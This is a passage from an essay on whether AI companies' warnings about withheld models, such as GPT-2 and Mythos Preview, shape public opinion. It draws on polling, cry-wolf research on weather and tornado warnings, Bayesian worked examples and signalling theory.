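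That test would not be difficult. Researchers could show all participants the same description of a dangerous model and vary only the ending: the company releases it, withholds it, or withholds it after an outside body has confirmed the danger. They could then ask separately how dangerous the model seems, whether the company is sincere, and whether it has the right to decide.

### What else changed at the same time

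The timing of these trends gives little reason to attribute them to withheld releases. Quinnipiac's harm figure rose by 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, a period in which no leading developer prominently announced that it was withholding a model. The March survey ended 15 days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. AI was already unpopular by then. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters, completed on 3 March, in which 26% had a favourable view of AI and 46% a negative one. Only Iran scored lower among the subjects listed in the poll. In a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) in February and March, 42% expected AI to have a negative effect on the country over the next decade and 17% a positive one.

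Quinnipiac's figure did not rise over the next six months, which brought the most dramatic warnings so far, from Mythos Preview to the calls for a slowdown. The earlier increase came before these warnings, so they could not have caused it. They may still have changed what people feared or how they saw the companies. The September questions about survival and company leaders were not in the March release, so the answers can't be compared.

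Worry about jobs may better explain the fall in trust. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. In Gallup's survey, this fear rose most among adults under 30, from 62% to 75%, and trust in businesses also fell steeply among the young. These results fit that explanation, though something else could be causing both the worry and the loss of trust.

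Data centres have brought AI into local politics. In March people opposed building one in their own community by 65% to 24%, most often because of electricity costs and water use, which don't depend on whether a model is dangerous.

Fake pictures and videos also affect people directly. In the March survey, 28% said they had shared a video they later learned was made by AI. Slingshot Strategies got its most strongly negative answers to its question about the sexualised images made by Musk's chatbot Grok, although 13% had not heard of them.

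Party politics also affects how people answer surveys about AI. In October, about three quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, and 67% of all adults disapproved of how President Trump was handling it. When a president takes a side on a technology, some voters' answers about it partly reflect their opinion of the president.

The change in opinion has been general, extending even to education, where no company had withheld a model over possible harm. The share of respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good in education rose from 54% to 64% between April 2025 and March 2026, almost as much as the share for daily life.

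### Evidence from other countries

Nearly all of these surveys are American, and there is much less evidence from other countries. Zhang and Dafoe found that 82% of Americans in 2018 thought AI and robots needed careful management, similar to the result of the EU's own 2017 survey of people in the European Union. Both results measure caution about the technology rather than trust in companies.

In spring 2025, Pew asked its question about concern and excitement over AI in 25 countries. In the median country, 34% of people were more concerned than excited, compared with about half in the United States and Italy and 16% in South Korea. People in all these countries could read about the same models and warnings. American companies' announcements get more attention in the United States, which may explain some of the gap. It doesn't explain why concern was about as common in Italy as in the United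 States, and about three times as common as in South Korea.

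## Do failed warnings make people ignore the next one?

Since at least the 1980s, researchers have studied whether a failed warning makes people ignore the next one, though for dangers other than AI. The cry-wolf effect is a loss of response after false alarms, which are warnings that no harm follows. The name comes from Aesop's fable of a shepherd boy who shouts "wolf" so often for no reason that nobody comes when a real wolf attacks. *Socio-meteorology* (2021), a paper on flood warnings, calls the effect's existence "still debatable", although most people take it for granted.

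### Electric shocks and icy roads

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz ran the classic experiments on false alarms and described them in *Cry Wolf* (1984). He warned volunteers that a painful electric shock was coming, then cancelled it. According to Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms*, every false alarm made the warnings less credible. In one series, the warning had three stages and volunteers had three minutes to protect themselves. Most of those who protected themselves did so as soon as the first stage began, so they apparently decided at once whether to take the warning seriously.

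The volunteers had little information besides the warning, which may be why the effect was so clear. Outside a laboratory, people can also look at the sky or ask a neighbour.

*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) used a more realistic task. Each of the 354 students managed the roads of an imaginary town. Every night they could pay $1,000 in pretend money to salt the roads, or risk a $5,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. Salting therefore saved money on average when the chance of freezing was above 20%. A computer program advised most of the students. It recommended salting at a 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% chance of freezing, depending on the group, so some groups saw more false alarms than others.

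Students made worse decisions when the false-alarm rate was very high or very low, but lowering it slightly did not significantly change how often they followed the advice. The rates ranged only from 53% to 68%, so most of the program's recommendations were wrong in every group. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when a source that people trust starts to make mistakes.

Students followed the advice more often and made better decisions when they were told the chance of frost. A mild night doesn't prove a forecast wrong if it gave a 30% chance of frost. OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 was hedged but gave no probability.

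The task also shows that good advice can produce many false alarms. The program's advice was most profitable when it recommended salt once the chance of frost reached 20%, yet 64% of those recommendations proved unnecessary. If delaying a model for a few months does little harm compared with what the model might do, a sensible company will likewise withhold many models that turn out to be harmless.

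In a 2023 experiment that Nautilus describes, Katharina Hembach-Stunden and colleagues tested how people respond to missed dangers as well as false alarms. Participants saw forecasts for ten seasons and could spend points on protection against extreme weather. Those whose forecasts often raised false alarms spent less than those with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed dangers spent more, even when a safe season was forecast, because they had stopped believing forecasts of safety. An AI company that wrongly calls a model safe may lose trust in the same way.

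### Tornado warnings

About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning that no tornado touches down in the warned area before the warning expires. The share varies from place to place, and researchers have used this variation to test whether false alarms make people more likely to ignore later warnings.

In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. They found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms, after allowing for other differences. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the local false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, which is roughly the difference between an average area and a fairly bad one. But they had no data on what people did when they heard a warning, so something else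 about those areas might explain the deaths.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, telephoned 804 households within weeks of 17 weather events, most of which included a tornado, and asked what people had done in response. People in counties with higher false alarm rates were less likely to have protected themselves. The study estimated that a false alarm rate ten percentage points higher was associated with about 18% lower odds of taking any protective action.

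People did not seem to know how common false alarms were. On a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (all the time), 65% rated false alarms in their area at 1 or 2, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. Their ratings also did not predict whether they took shelter. It is hard to see how false alarms could discourage people who don't notice them. People may learn to ignore warnings without being able to say why, or the counties may differ in some other way. The false-alarm rate varied only between the 17 places, so the result is less certain than 804 interviews would suggest. Only 11% of the households in the sample responded, and Trainor and colleagues urged caution.

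*False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) found a more intuitive pattern. People who thought the National Weather Service's warnings were inaccurate trusted it less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would act on a hypothetical warning. Opinions of the warnings' accuracy partly reflected the Service's actual record. The survey was apparently the one of 4,006 people in tornado-prone regions that Ripberger and colleagues had described at a conference in 2013. People who say they would take shelter may not do so when a real warning comes.

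*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) studied more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and did not find that false alarms made them ignore tornado warnings. The actual false-alarm rate did not predict whether people protected themselves, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to do so. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely notice more false alarms and also take more precautions.

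Tornado warnings probably do have a cry-wolf effect, but it is too weak and inconsistent for surveys to detect reliably. People seem to tolerate many false alarms when shelter is close and the danger could kill them.

### When people stop listening

The effect can be much stronger when one source is repeatedly and obviously wrong. In July 2020, a work crew in Carnation, Washington, accidentally set off a siren warning that a dam upstream had failed, and residents fled or prepared to die. The siren raised eight false alarms in four years. Each time, according to Nautilus, the mayor drove to the evacuation site and found that nobody was following him.

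A single false alarm can have opposite effects on different people. In January 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent phones a warning of an incoming missile and took 38 minutes to correct it. In a later survey, at least one person said they could never trust the agency again, while others said they would be better prepared next time.

People can also tire of warnings about a real danger. The University of Michigan's *Researchers find lifesaving impact of early warning systems in Ukraine* (2023) reports that public alerts and the response to them prevented as many as 45% of casualties in the first months of the war, but that the alerts became less effective over time. So if fewer people respond to AI warnings in a few years, that won't prove the earlier warnings were false.

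No one seems to have tested whether the cry-wolf effect applies to AI companies' warnings, and it probably does only in part. Carnation's residents heard repeated false alarms from the same siren, and knew within the hour that the dam was intact. AI companies have issued fewer warnings about withheld models, over several years, and people still argue about which were wrong. Most citizens also have no protective step to take, such as going to a storm shelter, so ignoring an AI warning may not change what they do. The people who could act on the Mythos Preview warning, such as Mozilla's engineers, mostly did, regardless of what they remembered about GPT-2.

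The UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) recommends that people who issue warnings be open, which can limit scepticism about both the message and its source. In *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (2019), Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi modelled people deciding whether an evacuation order is real. They found benefits in announcing drills beforehand, which is relevant to GPT-2 because few people knew that the decision to withhold it was partly a drill.

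### What it means when nothing happens

People often treat a quiet period after a warning as proof that the warning was wrong. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, gives the amount by which it should change their minds:

*P*(dangerous | no harm) = *P*(no harm | dangerous) × *P*(dangerous) / *P*(no harm)

The bar means "given", so the left side is the chance that a model is dangerous given that nobody has seen any harm. Suppose that half of all withheld models are dangerous. A dangerous model that stays withheld causes no visible harm in 80% of cases, because few people can misuse it. Once released, it causes no visible harm in only 20% of cases. A harmless model never causes any. (These numbers are invented.)

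Suppose developers withhold 100 models, 50 of them dangerous. If all 100 stay withheld, 40 of the dangerous models and all 50 harmless ones cause no visible harm. A model that causes no visible harm then has a 44% chance of being dangerous (40 of 90), barely below the original 50%. If the developers release all 100, only 10 of the dangerous models cause no visible harm, along with the 50 harmless ones, and the chance falls to 17% (10 of 60).

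This numerical example of the preparedness paradox assumes that somebody would notice the harm. If half of the harmful releases went unnoticed, 30 of the dangerous models would appear to have caused no harm, instead of 10, and the absence of visible harm would lower the chance of danger only to 38%. Voice-cloning fraud may be one such unnoticed harm.

### How much one false alarm should cost a company

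A listener also has to decide how much to believe the next warning. If 30% of new models are dangerous and a company warns about 90% of those, the value of its warning depends on how often it also warns about harmless models.

Suppose 30 of 100 models are dangerous, and the company warns about 27 of them. If it also warns about 10% of the 70 harmless models, it raises 7 false alarms. Then 27 of its 34 warnings are right, so a warning should raise a listener's estimate of the chance that a model is dangerous from 30% to 79%. If the company instead warns about 40% of the harmless models, it raises 28 false alarms. Then only 27 of its 55 warnings are right, and a warning should raise the estimate to 49%.

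Suppose listeners don't know whether a company is careful or alarmist, and think the two equally likely. A first warning should then raise their belief that the danger is real to 61%. If it turns out to be a false alarm, they should think the company more likely to be alarmist, because alarmist companies are four times as likely to raise false alarms. The next warning should then raise their belief to only 53%. After a second false alarm the figure is 50%, and further false alarms can't push it below 49%.

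On these assumptions, a false alarm is a reason to discount the next warning somewhat, but not to ignore it. Even the alarmist company's warning is a reason to think danger more likely than before. Whether a 49% chance is enough to act on depends on the downsides of acting. The students with the salt trucks should have acted whenever the chance was above 20%. People who dismiss a new warning with "they said that about GPT-2" are probably overcorrecting, unless they think the company would warn about harmless models nearly as often as about dangerous ones.

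### Warnings that also advertise

Some critics think failed warnings about AI do make people ignore the next one, because a warning about a model's power also advertises it. Unlike the weather service, AI companies sell what they warn about. Warnings about AI can also attract investors, as John Thickstun argued about OpenAI. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* notes that Anthropic raised $30 billion in February 2026.

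Economists call a statement "cheap talk" when making it brings the speaker no direct expense or penalty. Listeners can learn from it only to the extent that their interests match the speaker's. Joel Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models an adviser who may be a friend or an enemy, and whose advice the listener can check only afterwards. An enemy has reason to tell the truth while little is at stake, so that the listener will believe a lie when it matters more. By this logic, a company's record of accurate warnings about small dangers doesn't guarantee that it is honest about a large one.

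In Sobel's model, an adviser loses all credibility after one lie, because a friendly adviser never gets the facts wrong. AI companies can make honest mistakes about what a model will do, so one failed warning is much weaker evidence of bad faith.

A warning is more convincing when the speaker gives something up to make it. Economists call this a costly signal, and it works only if a dishonest speaker would lose too much by copying it. Suppose a company could earn $500 million by releasing a model now. If it believes the model is dangerous, it also expects lawsuits and lost customers to cost it $600 million, so it would rather wait. If it believes the model is harmless, waiting means giving up $500 million, and the publicity from a false warning, worth perhaps $50 million, wouldn't make up for that. So only a company that believes the model is dangerous would withhold it.

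But if the company is so short of chips that it could earn only $20 million from an early release, a false warning that brings $50 million of publicity is profitable. Outsiders then learn almost nothing from its decision to withhold the model. This is why it mattered whether Anthropic had enough chips to offer Mythos Preview to the public in April. Similarly, Jacob Coxon's resignation was stronger evidence of sincerity than an executive's speech, because he gave up shares in Anthropic to make his warning.

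Critics can spread the advertisement too. In a 2021 essay, Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. He complained that academics and journalists accept a company's boasts and turn them into frightening predictions without first asking whether the product works. Some coverage of GPT-2 fits this description well. But readers can't use Vinsel's argument to tell which dangers are exaggerated. The flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox were real, even if finding them also helped Anthropic's reputation.

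The advertising theory also doesn't account for the risk that warnings will turn the public against AI companies. Several AI chief executives told Axios privately that they feared a movement to ban AI before the 2028 election. Warnings that impress investors can also frighten voters into demanding regulation, and that risk makes the warnings somewhat more credible.

A person's warning can be both sincere and self-interested. Steve Dowling, a former technology executive, described the warnings as "part fundraising" and "probably a little part ego", while Paul Keary, who runs a consultancy for executives, said that some executives argue their concern is genuine. In the late 1880s Thomas Edison, whose company sold direct current, campaigned against his rival's alternating current as deadly, and he seems to have believed what he said. Alternating current did kill people, but better wiring made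 it safe enough for homes.

An executive like Edison can warn too often without lying, because people find a danger easier to believe in when it suits them. That alone could move a company from the 10% in the example towards the 40%. Outside testing helps with both sincere and insincere warnings because it doesn't depend on what the speaker believes. This fits the Engagious focus groups, where conservatives gave more weight to the Hugging Face break-in than to the word of chief executives.

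### Have AI safety advocates cried wolf at all?

The wider movement of people who warn about catastrophe has faced the same charge as the companies. At a New York Times event in late 2024, the columnist Kevin Roose said AI safety advocates had a crying-wolf problem because companies kept releasing systems that did not end the world.

The advocates' best reply is that hardly any of them had predicted that those systems would cause a disaster. OpenAI warned that GPT-2 could be used for fake news, spam and impersonation. The March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training, and the statement on extinction two months later, gave no date for a disaster. Advocates have also proposed strict rules for models that turned out to be fairly harmless, but they could do so without predicting harm, just as a city can require sprinklers in a hotel without expecting it to burn down.

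This is a better answer to the charge of failed predictions than to the charge of poor judgement. In 2023 The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, proposed strict safety requirements for models trained with at least 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Meta had already released Llama 2, which was above that level, without any catastrophe. People who hear such a proposal reasonably assume that its backers think the danger is close, and some activists on social media have encouraged that assumption by exaggerating test results.

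Harmless releases so far are also weak evidence about much stronger models. They are strong evidence against claims that a particular released model would be catastrophic, but only weak evidence against the view that the danger begins at a level of capability no model has reached. A warning without a capability level or a date can't be proved wrong, though, which gives sceptics a fair reason to discount it. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, did give a date range in 2023, when he estimated that AI would become smarter than people within 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't be called a false alarm before 2043.
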